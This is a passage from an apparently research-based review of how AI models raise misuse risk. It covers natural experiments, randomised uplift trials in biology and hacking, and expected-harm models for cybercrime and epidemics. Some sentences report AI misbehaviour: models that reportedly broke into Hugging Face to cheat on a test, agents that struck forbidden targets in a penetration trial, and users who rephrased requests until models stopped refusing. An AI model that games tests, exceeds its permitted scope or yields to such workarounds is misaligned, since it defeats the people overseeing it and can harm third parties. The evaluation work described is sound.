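Researchers could treat the release or withdrawal of a model, or a change in who may use it, as a natural experiment, like the removal of coal gas and the pesticide bans. They would count one kind of crime before and after the change, and compare it with crimes or places the change didn't affect. The count would have to come from records whose collection the change doesn't affect, such as insurance claims. A developer's count of banned accounts wouldn't work, because companies often tighten their monitoring when they release a stronger model.

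Companies release AI models so close together that a rise in fraud in June might be due to a model released in May, a rival model released in April, or criminals learning to use one released in January. Publicity about a release may also lead more people to try a crime and more victims to report one.

A model's withdrawal is easier to date, but attackers may switch to another model. If crime stays level, the withdrawn model may have been useless to criminals, or its substitutes may have been just as good. Comparing crime before and after the withdrawal would measure the effect of one model, not of AI as a whole, and the same is true of a comparison with a post-AI baseline.

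Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but the delay before open models catch up with closed ones might help show whether developers' protections prevent attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Similar capabilities are therefore available first with the developers' protections and later without them. If a type of attack became more common only after the open release, the protections had probably been limiting it. But defenders would have used the months in between to prepare, so the lack of a rise would be hard to interpret.

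### Assigning access at random

Researchers can give an AI model to a random half of a group of volunteers and set everyone a safe task that resembles part of a harmful one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, measured or not. None of the gun studies could do this, because researchers could not randomly assign guns to angry men.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with web search and the other tools they would normally have, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Without the AI-only condition, researchers couldn't tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's answer.

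Their main measure is the uplift ratio,

*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

so a ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. To find out whether the pair did better than either partner, they divide instead by whichever is higher, the person's score alone or the AI's. When people without AI never succeed, *U* becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability.

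The ratio can rank dangers in the wrong order, although it is easy to understand. A model that raises success from 2% to 10% has a ratio of 5, and one that raises it from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3. With the same number of attempts and the same harm per success, the second model adds five times as much expected harm. The ratio is also less comparable across tasks than Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. If judges rate plans from 1 to 5 and AI raises the average from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If the same scale is labeled 0 to 4, the average rises from 1 to 3 and the ratio is 3.

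They also want larger trials, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest that a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, perhaps a fivefold increase. By the usual formula, that takes about 80 people per group if AI raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, about 470 if from 1% to 5%, and about 4,900 if from 0.1% to 0.5%. The hardest tasks, where success is rarest, therefore need the most volunteers. Four of the nine earlier experiments in their review are listed without a sample size.

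Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they must substitute a safe task, and the test is useful only if results on that task predict results on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on 18 features, such as the expertise and materials required, and trusting a safe task only if it has predicted results on similar tasks. Their standard is unclear because in the main text they require the safe task to explain more than 25% of the variation in the other results, while in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would explain about 6%. Researchers can check such predictions only against other tasks that are safe enough to run.

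Randomisation also balances intent between the groups in a trial, but it doesn't give volunteers a real intent to cause harm. A paid volunteer may give up after an afternoon, while someone with a grievance might keep going for months. A trial of volunteers will therefore understate AI's effect on persistent people if AI helps them most, and overstate it if they would have succeeded without AI. A developer could study real users by randomly choosing which accounts get a new capability first, but anyone not chosen could open another account or use a competitor's model.

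### Where the analogy breaks

The Boston study drew on 220 deaths. Researchers can't estimate the risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe by counting cases, because they hope there will be none. Even ten years without one would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 26% a year. Researchers therefore have to infer the risk from lesser crimes and from single steps of larger ones, but a model that makes small thefts easier may not help with an attack that also needs a laboratory.

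Defenders can use AI too. Guns also have defensive uses, but AI can fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. According to CSIS, AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 fixes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time when neither side has AI, 40% when only the attacker does, 5% when only the defender does and 15% when both do. AI makes the attacker three times as likely to succeed if the defender also has it, and four times as likely if not. But giving AI to both sides raises the success rate only from 10% to 15%, and a test on an undefended network can't measure that smaller effect.

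Braga and Cook could repeat Zimring's test half a century later because a .38 in Boston in 2014 did much the same thing as a .38 in Chicago in 1967. AI capabilities change much faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Sri Lanka's suicide figures covered four years after a ban began to take effect, and at the rate AISI estimated, task length would double about ten times in that period. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and uplift in trials of older models. That would save time, but four of the nine experiments they reviewed reported no uplift figure, so there is little data on which to base a forecast.

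A gun works for anyone who fires it, but a model may help one person and refuse another who asks for the same thing in a more suspicious way. What a model can do for someone therefore depends partly on what that person seems to intend, so a researcher can't vary capability and intent separately. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the closed models they tested, so their results show what those models can do, not what a customer would get. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Running each test with safeguards on and off would show how much protection they give, but only against the workarounds the testers tried.

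Weapon research also assumes that a person is behind every attack. In the 2025 espionage case, the agent chose most of the steps, but the group chose the targets and made the main decisions, so researchers could in principle hold its goal constant. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and no person had wanted them to. Without a human attacker, there is no human intent to hold constant, so researchers need to measure the model's own propensity to do such things.

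## What have controlled trials of AI assistance found?

Researchers running randomised trials of AI assistance hold intent fixed by giving everyone the same goal and varying only access to AI. In most trials they simply set a task, but in some they also write out the intent behind it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Each participant received about a page on the life history, radicalisation and motives of the attacker they were to play. In three of the four scenarios, the attacker acted alone with $7,500.

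Such experiments are usually called uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. In the largest trial in a physical laboratory, the group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them both AI and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from fields outside biology.

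Participants worked alone, in up to 39 sessions of four hours, on five tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The instructions stated only the objective, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Those with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

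Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before the work began, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. The outcome was completing all three core tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate (95% confidence interval).

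The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against the very large effect that many people expected, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

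Other measures tended to favour the AI group. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who attended less makes it less certain that the two groups were alike to begin with.

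Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps come in sequence, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step, which makes this result less decisive than it sounds. Using a statistical model chosen after the fact that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI probably helped novices to begin and to get further, but few of them reached the end with or without it.

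### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that required no laboratory work. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions about viruses to long design and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. All of them could search the web, and in the AI condition they could also consult several models from mid-2025 and compare the answers.

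Ten of the participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy. They alternated between working with and without AI over two months, so each could serve as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and usually did one long task, either with or without AI.

Access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates the gain because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The effect is still large, and even the lower end of the interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

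Novices with AI scored higher than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight question sets, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On one virology test, the average score was 0.05 for novices with only the internet, 0.22 for experts and 0.28 for novices with AI. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may have come from having more time.

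The exception was a long virology problem, on which people scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is not very reliable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped less here because everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance and didn't have to search for it. If they are right, AI's advantage depends heavily on how much useful material the comparison group already has, so the choice of baseline matters here too. But their analysis of the written answers suggested that AI improved scores more by correcting major errors than by finding information.

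### How can both results be right?

The simplest explanation is that AI helps more with thinking than with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that the gain may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A written answer only has to be correct, but someone growing cells also has to keep them uncontaminated and notice when they look unhealthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a small pilot study, argues that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. In the eight-week trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a skilled person does the work.

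The two trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, while the laboratory trial's main result depended on completing three tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of novices can do the first task and a tenth of those can also do the other two. If AI raises the 60% to 75% but the tenth stays the same, the share who complete all three rises from 6% to 7.5%, which a trial of 153 people has almost no chance of detecting. AI would have made a real difference to the first task, but most novices would still be unable to complete the other two.

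Chance may also explain some of the conflict. By a rough calculation, the laboratory result is compatible with anything from a fivefold fall in the odds of completion to a threefold rise. The top of that range just overlaps the bottom of the range Zhang and colleagues found.

Practice in using AI could matter too. Everyone in the laboratory trial had a four-hour introduction to using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though pictures might have helped the models work out what had gone wrong. For the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. By contrast, some people in the computer-based study had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts. Still, lack of practice can't easily explain everything, because the heaviest users of AI in the laboratory were not significantly better at growing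 cells than the lightest.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Planning an attack is harder than answering a question but easier than carrying the attack out. In the experiment with assigned attackers, Gupta and colleagues, who worked for Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested a model before its release. Some participants planned with AI from the start, some used only the internet, and some planned with the internet and then revised their plans with AI. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

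Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if AI improved at least one score by a tenth of its range, the improvement was statistically significant, and it appeared in both new and revised plans. Only radiological attacks met these criteria. Yet for every type of attack, specialists rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-quality instruction. A model can evidently write expert-quality instruction without giving people a material advantage over the internet. Amazon then added training and filters against the radiological uses, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second test.

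The comparison of revised plans is flawed because no group revised its plans without AI. People may improve a plan on a second attempt anyway, so the extra time could make AI look more helpful than it was. However, requiring an effect in both comparisons makes it easier to miss a real one. Nobody could test the plans, so the specialists had to guess their chances of success.

Experts may gain from AI as well. For its April 2026 report on the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that report, the average score in the virology trial was 0.27 without AI and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. People using the model still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, any of which could presumably ruin a real attempt. A much higher score on written work can therefore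 make success in a laboratory only slightly more likely.

### Breaking into computers

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because researchers can build a network, let volunteers attack it and see whether they get in. AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of this kind, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom had AI models from 2025, and covered three complete attacks of varying difficulty.

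AI had little clear effect on how many people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The novices gained most on the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

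The trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team gave the challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, including those that had defeated nearly all the volunteers, in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total. The instructions showed no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the software could now do the same. They didn't repeat the experiment with novices, but if the user only has to type a simple request, most novices would probably succeed.

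*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer trial with human participants and software from late 2026. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems with the owner's permission. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more for serious ones. The researchers also let the agent try once by itself.

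| Outcome | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average actions against forbidden targets | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so AI clearly helped, even though the best individual score (158) came from someone without it. The agent used an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it rarely refused this kind of work. They infer that people and AI together can get deeper into a network than either can alone. The comparison with unaided people supports this, but the comparison with the agent is weak. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, so an agent as good as a person with AI would fail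 about one time in three.

The last row of the table suggests that such trials may not hold intent fixed. Everyone had the same goal and list of permitted targets, yet 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside the list, compared with two of those without. Four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's forbidden actions, but the difference remains when they are excluded. Giving people the same goal therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act the same way. An agent may reach the goal in ways its user didn't ask for, and a trial that records only success would count this as better performance.

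### When AI does better by itself

AI alone also scored higher than people with AI on many of the biology problems. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.49 and novices with AI scored 0.25. The novices scored clearly higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, with 0.28 against 0.21 for the best model. But Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to that test early because a few participants had found its questions online, so the novices' lead may be partly spurious.

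People can get poor results from a capable model by misunderstanding its answers, asking the wrong question or trusting their own judgement when the model is right. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the laboratory trial, argues in an essay for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that a trial with human users measures the model's ability and the users' skill together. A poor result could come from either, and it could improve without a new model if people got more practice or someone built a better tool around the old one.

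For work done entirely on a computer, researchers therefore can't safely infer what a model can do from how much it helps the average volunteer. If the model does better in the AI-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, researchers should treat the higher score as what an attacker could achieve by letting the model work alone. The RAND tests are the clearest example, because someone who had seen only the human trial would have concluded that the harder attacks were out of nearly everyone's reach.

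Laboratory work is different because a chatbot can't do the physical work, so success depends partly on the user's skill. Models' high scores on biology questions had led people to expect far more from novices than they achieved, and a trial with human users was the right way to test this. Such a trial would be less informative if automated laboratories did the physical work, since a person could then pass the model's instructions to a machine.

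A person who intends harm still needs some ability to act on advice from AI. If the AI can carry out the whole task itself, that person may need little more than the intent and access to the system.

### What volunteers leave out

Volunteers in these trials are pretending to be attackers. Reading about an attacker's grievances may help them plan as the attacker would, but it can't make them want to kill anyone. They also have no reason to fear prison. A real desire to kill could lead attackers to do better with AI than volunteers do, while fear of prison could lead them to do worse. These differences therefore don't establish that real attackers would do much better overall.

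Greater persistence, for example, could make AI matter more or less, depending on whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. Part of what novices gained in the hacking trial may have been encouragement, which a determined attacker wouldn't need. In the laboratory trial, participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so poor attendance can't explain most of the failures. But they weren't allowed to study at home, which a real attacker could do.

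AI may be more valuable to someone who needs secrecy. An attacker who asks a biologist for help might be reported, a risk that a trial volunteer doesn't face. Hong and colleagues barred both groups from asking other people anything, which matches the situation of a lone attacker with nobody to trust, but not that of a group that includes a trained biologist. Using a commercial chatbot also carries some risk because the company may keep records, but an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer avoids that risk.

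Money matters because the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, while real attackers would have to buy or steal the equipment and supplies without attracting attention. The completion rates of 5% and 7% therefore overstate how many novices could do the same work on their own, even if the comparison between the two groups is fair. A rich organisation could also hire experts, who might not need AI's help or might get much more out of it than a novice could.

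Refusals affect volunteers and attackers differently too. Half of the people with AI in the hacking trial had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three more tries to get an answer. By contrast, 90% of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A paid participant may give up after a refusal, while someone who badly wants the answer will rephrase the question or find another model. Trials with the safeguards on could therefore understate how useful AI is to attackers.

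Righetti seems right to say that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. The results still show how access to AI changes what ordinary people can do toward a given goal in a given time, but we can only guess whether malicious people would gain more or less from it.

### Would a harder trial settle it?

The laboratory trial tested only the danger of a novice learning standard procedures. Righetti argues in the METR essay that researchers should start piloting harder trials, including ones in which experts work on new problems. Trials with experts would be more difficult to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before.

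He has also described a much more demanding test, in which novices would get $50,000, three months and something like a garage laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and get past sellers' customer checks by themselves, which would bring back several of the obstacles that earlier trials removed. A large payment for anyone who succeeded would give them a reason to persist.

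If only the group with AI succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the model had given novices a dangerous ability. If both groups failed, that would be reassuring about people with similar time, money and skill, but not about trained biologists. If almost everyone fails, researchers also can't tell whether AI brought participants close to succeeding unless they record each step.

Suppose instead that most people in both groups succeeded. The danger would be real, and worse than most experts believe, but AI would not be the cause. Making models refuse such requests would do little good if people could manage with a search engine, and governments would do better to control the materials and equipment. But if 90% succeeded without AI, it could hardly raise the success rate, so the trial couldn't show whether AI would help with a more dangerous virus. The most informative task is one that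 some people can complete unaided but many can't.

Even when the task is well chosen, new models can make a trial's results outdated. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check whether cheaper tests of each new model are still good predictors. This would work for a model that stays under its developer's control, because the company could tighten the safeguards if a trial later found a problem. For an open-weight model, the results would come too late, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

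## How much expected harm does AI assistance add?

A trial can show how much AI improves people's chances of completing a task, but the resulting harm also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each success does. Researchers estimate expected harm with a risk model that multiplies these quantities. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so experts have to guess them.

### From a test score to a sum of money

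*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a six-step method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They tried it on cybercrime with a larger group of specialists in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

They first chose nine scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker type, target type and attack method. The scenarios range from an amateur sending phishing emails to a state's best hackers stealing missile designs. In one of the middle scenarios, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies and encrypts its files, and demands around $100,000. They included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the average of the nine would probably overstate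 AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

Next, they split the expected harm in each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They separated attackers from attempts because AI might bring in new criminals, let existing ones attack more often, or both. They divided the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

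Third, they estimated each factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They used crime statistics, industry reports and past cases, and had a specialist review each scenario. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he would have noticed a gross error, though not that the other nine figures were accurate.

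Fourth, they chose two tests to indicate what an AI model can do. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues asked experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably do a given test task and anything easier, but nothing harder. The experts then estimated each factor for attackers who had that model. The ransomware scenario required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. Of the 43 experts invited, nine accepted, which was enough for only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

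Finally, a computer picked a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses.

Because this calculation multiplies its factors, small guesses about each one can produce a large increase in expected harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Losses are $200 million a year. Now suppose experts think AI would bring in 10% more gangs, let each attack 25% more often, raise the success rate from 10% to 14%, and add 10% to the damage from each success. Losses would rise by 112%, to about $424 million. If every increase were half as large, losses would rise by 49%.

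### What the nine cyber models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI: the best available in autumn 2025, and a future system able to do every task in both tests. Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 AI, and were higher still with the future system. AI moved quickly toward that future level. By July 2026, the best score on Cybench was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues.

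Phishing had the largest increase with the AI of 2025. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. In this scenario, the attacker gets into someone's inbox and alters a genuine invoice so that the payment goes to him. This mostly takes research and persuasive writing, and AI models were good at both before they were good at breaking into networks.

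Beyond phishing, AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attempts.

Expected harm fell below the baseline in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that 2025 AI would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises.

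For quantities such as ransoms, the study calculated the average roughly as

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline ransom has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $12.5 million, which gives an average of about $2.8 million. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to $1.2 million because of AI, but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $2.4 million. The average falls to $1.3 million because the top of the range is much lower, even though the expert thought AI would help attackers. A fall produced this way isn't evidence about how AI affects attackers. The first reason is also unlikely to explain a large fall, because skilled hackers can stop using a tool that gets in their way.

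The simulated experts may have underestimated AI's effect in other scenarios too. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' answers implied much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities of success were within 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

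The human answers also had problems. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't looked at the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and the gap between the two groups is enough reason to follow that advice.

### An extra $68 billion a year?

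Anterola and colleagues used a similar approach to compare AI companies' safety thresholds, the points at which a company promises stronger protections. OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its own partly by how much expected harm a model would add. The researchers made the two comparable by translating both into dollars a year.

The baseline comes from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and included global spending on security but not stolen intellectual property or damage to reputations. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in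 2024, but many victims never report.

For their main estimate, Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI increases the number of attacks and raises the success rate of all but the two most capable classes of attacker. They kept the damage per successful attack fixed. They estimated that cybercrime would do $67.9 billion more harm a year, an increase of about 14%, if any customer could use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

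This figure illustrates the method and is not a measurement. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, attack volumes and effects of access restrictions themselves, and call them priors, or starting assumptions to replace when evidence arrives. They also divided the baseline among ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to $500 billion. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and common malware, but they acknowledge that this share results from how they divided the total.

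Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the estimate can move:

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion without AI | About $14 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion without AI | About $136 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels half the added phishing, fraud and common malware | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels all of it | $18.25 billion |

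The main estimate doesn't count any benefit defenders get from AI. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced against the common crimes that make up most of their total. If so, the true figure could be much lower.

They compare the result with a $1 billion threshold from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. Every row of the table exceeds it. They calculate that to stay below the threshold, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

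This conclusion is less informative than it sounds. A billion dollars is only 0.2% of the assumed baseline, so almost any popular tool that made online fraud slightly easier would add that much harm. The California law also refers to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Their proposed minimum safety threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figure. An AI model would reach it once it could complete the whole attack on the simulated company network, The Last Ones, at a rate clearly above zero, and several have since done so.

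### Can anyone put a number on an epidemic?

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons but decided that the evidence was too thin to give a number. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against records of break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that no comparable record exists of how many people try, how often they succeed or how many people die.

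They also found no test suitable as an indicator. A suitable test would have to cover the whole process from planning to release, be too hard for current AI models to master, and have support from several organisations. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and experimental design, while an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. If an attacker already has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect planning advice can at most double the overall chance of success. However, Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design software may be weakening the practical barriers too.

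Other researchers have asked experts for estimates despite the lack of data. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025. It asked them about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

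*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also examines how safeguards would change the forecast for 2028. Safeguards on AI models can remove only the part of the risk that AI adds. If, hypothetically, they prevented three-quarters of it, the median specialist's forecast of 1.5% would fall to 0.6%. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could lower the baseline risk too, because it affects attackers whether or not they use AI.

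AI models soon met at least part of the study's condition. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had already crossed one critical threshold that most experts had not expected until 2030. Scores have kept rising since. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test on which experts averaged about 22%.

That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5% a year. The specialists were guessing what such test scores would mean for the world, and the eight-week laboratory trial later found that AI helped novices less than people had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. Their forecasts also moved closer together. But they had also seen one another's answers, so some may simply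 have moved towards the group.

The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak would be twice as likely. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. For example, if a quarter of the baseline risk came from novices, making them five times as likely to succeed would double the total risk, with no added risk from anyone else.

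Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates that AI assistance might raise the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain. Their agreement only weakly supports his estimate, because they had seen it and were missing the same data he was.

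Such estimates are based on conditions like the one Murray and colleagues describe, in which the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points because of AI. The laboratory trial found no such increase on its own tasks, but its results were too uncertain to rule one out entirely.

### How much depends on guesses about motive?

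Expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts, which depends on how many people want to attack and what holds them back. A test of an AI model's hacking ability measures neither. In Murray and colleagues' study, much of the nine human experts' disagreement over the ransomware scenario was about what criminals want and fear.

Some doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because technical skill isn't the main barrier to entry. The well-known ransomware group LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the gang's name. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. They also disagreed about whether existing gangs would use the time AI saved them to attack more often, since more attacks could attract more police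 attention.

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, including the number of attackers, than for the probability of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. But Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the nine scenarios. Better tests of what AI can do would therefore leave much of that uncertainty in place.

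The method also leaves out the kind of correlation between factors that Cox warned about. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people might attack if attacks were more likely to succeed, but they don't model this directly. Suppose an expert thinks AI will multiply the success rate by either two or six, and the number of attackers by either one or three, with each possibility equally likely. The same estimates can produce different average increases in harm, depending on how the two factors are related. If they are unrelated, harm rises eightfold on average. If more attackers join only when the success rate rises sixfold, the average increase is tenfold. If police respond so strongly to the higher success rate that more attackers join only when the rate doubles, the average increase is sixfold.

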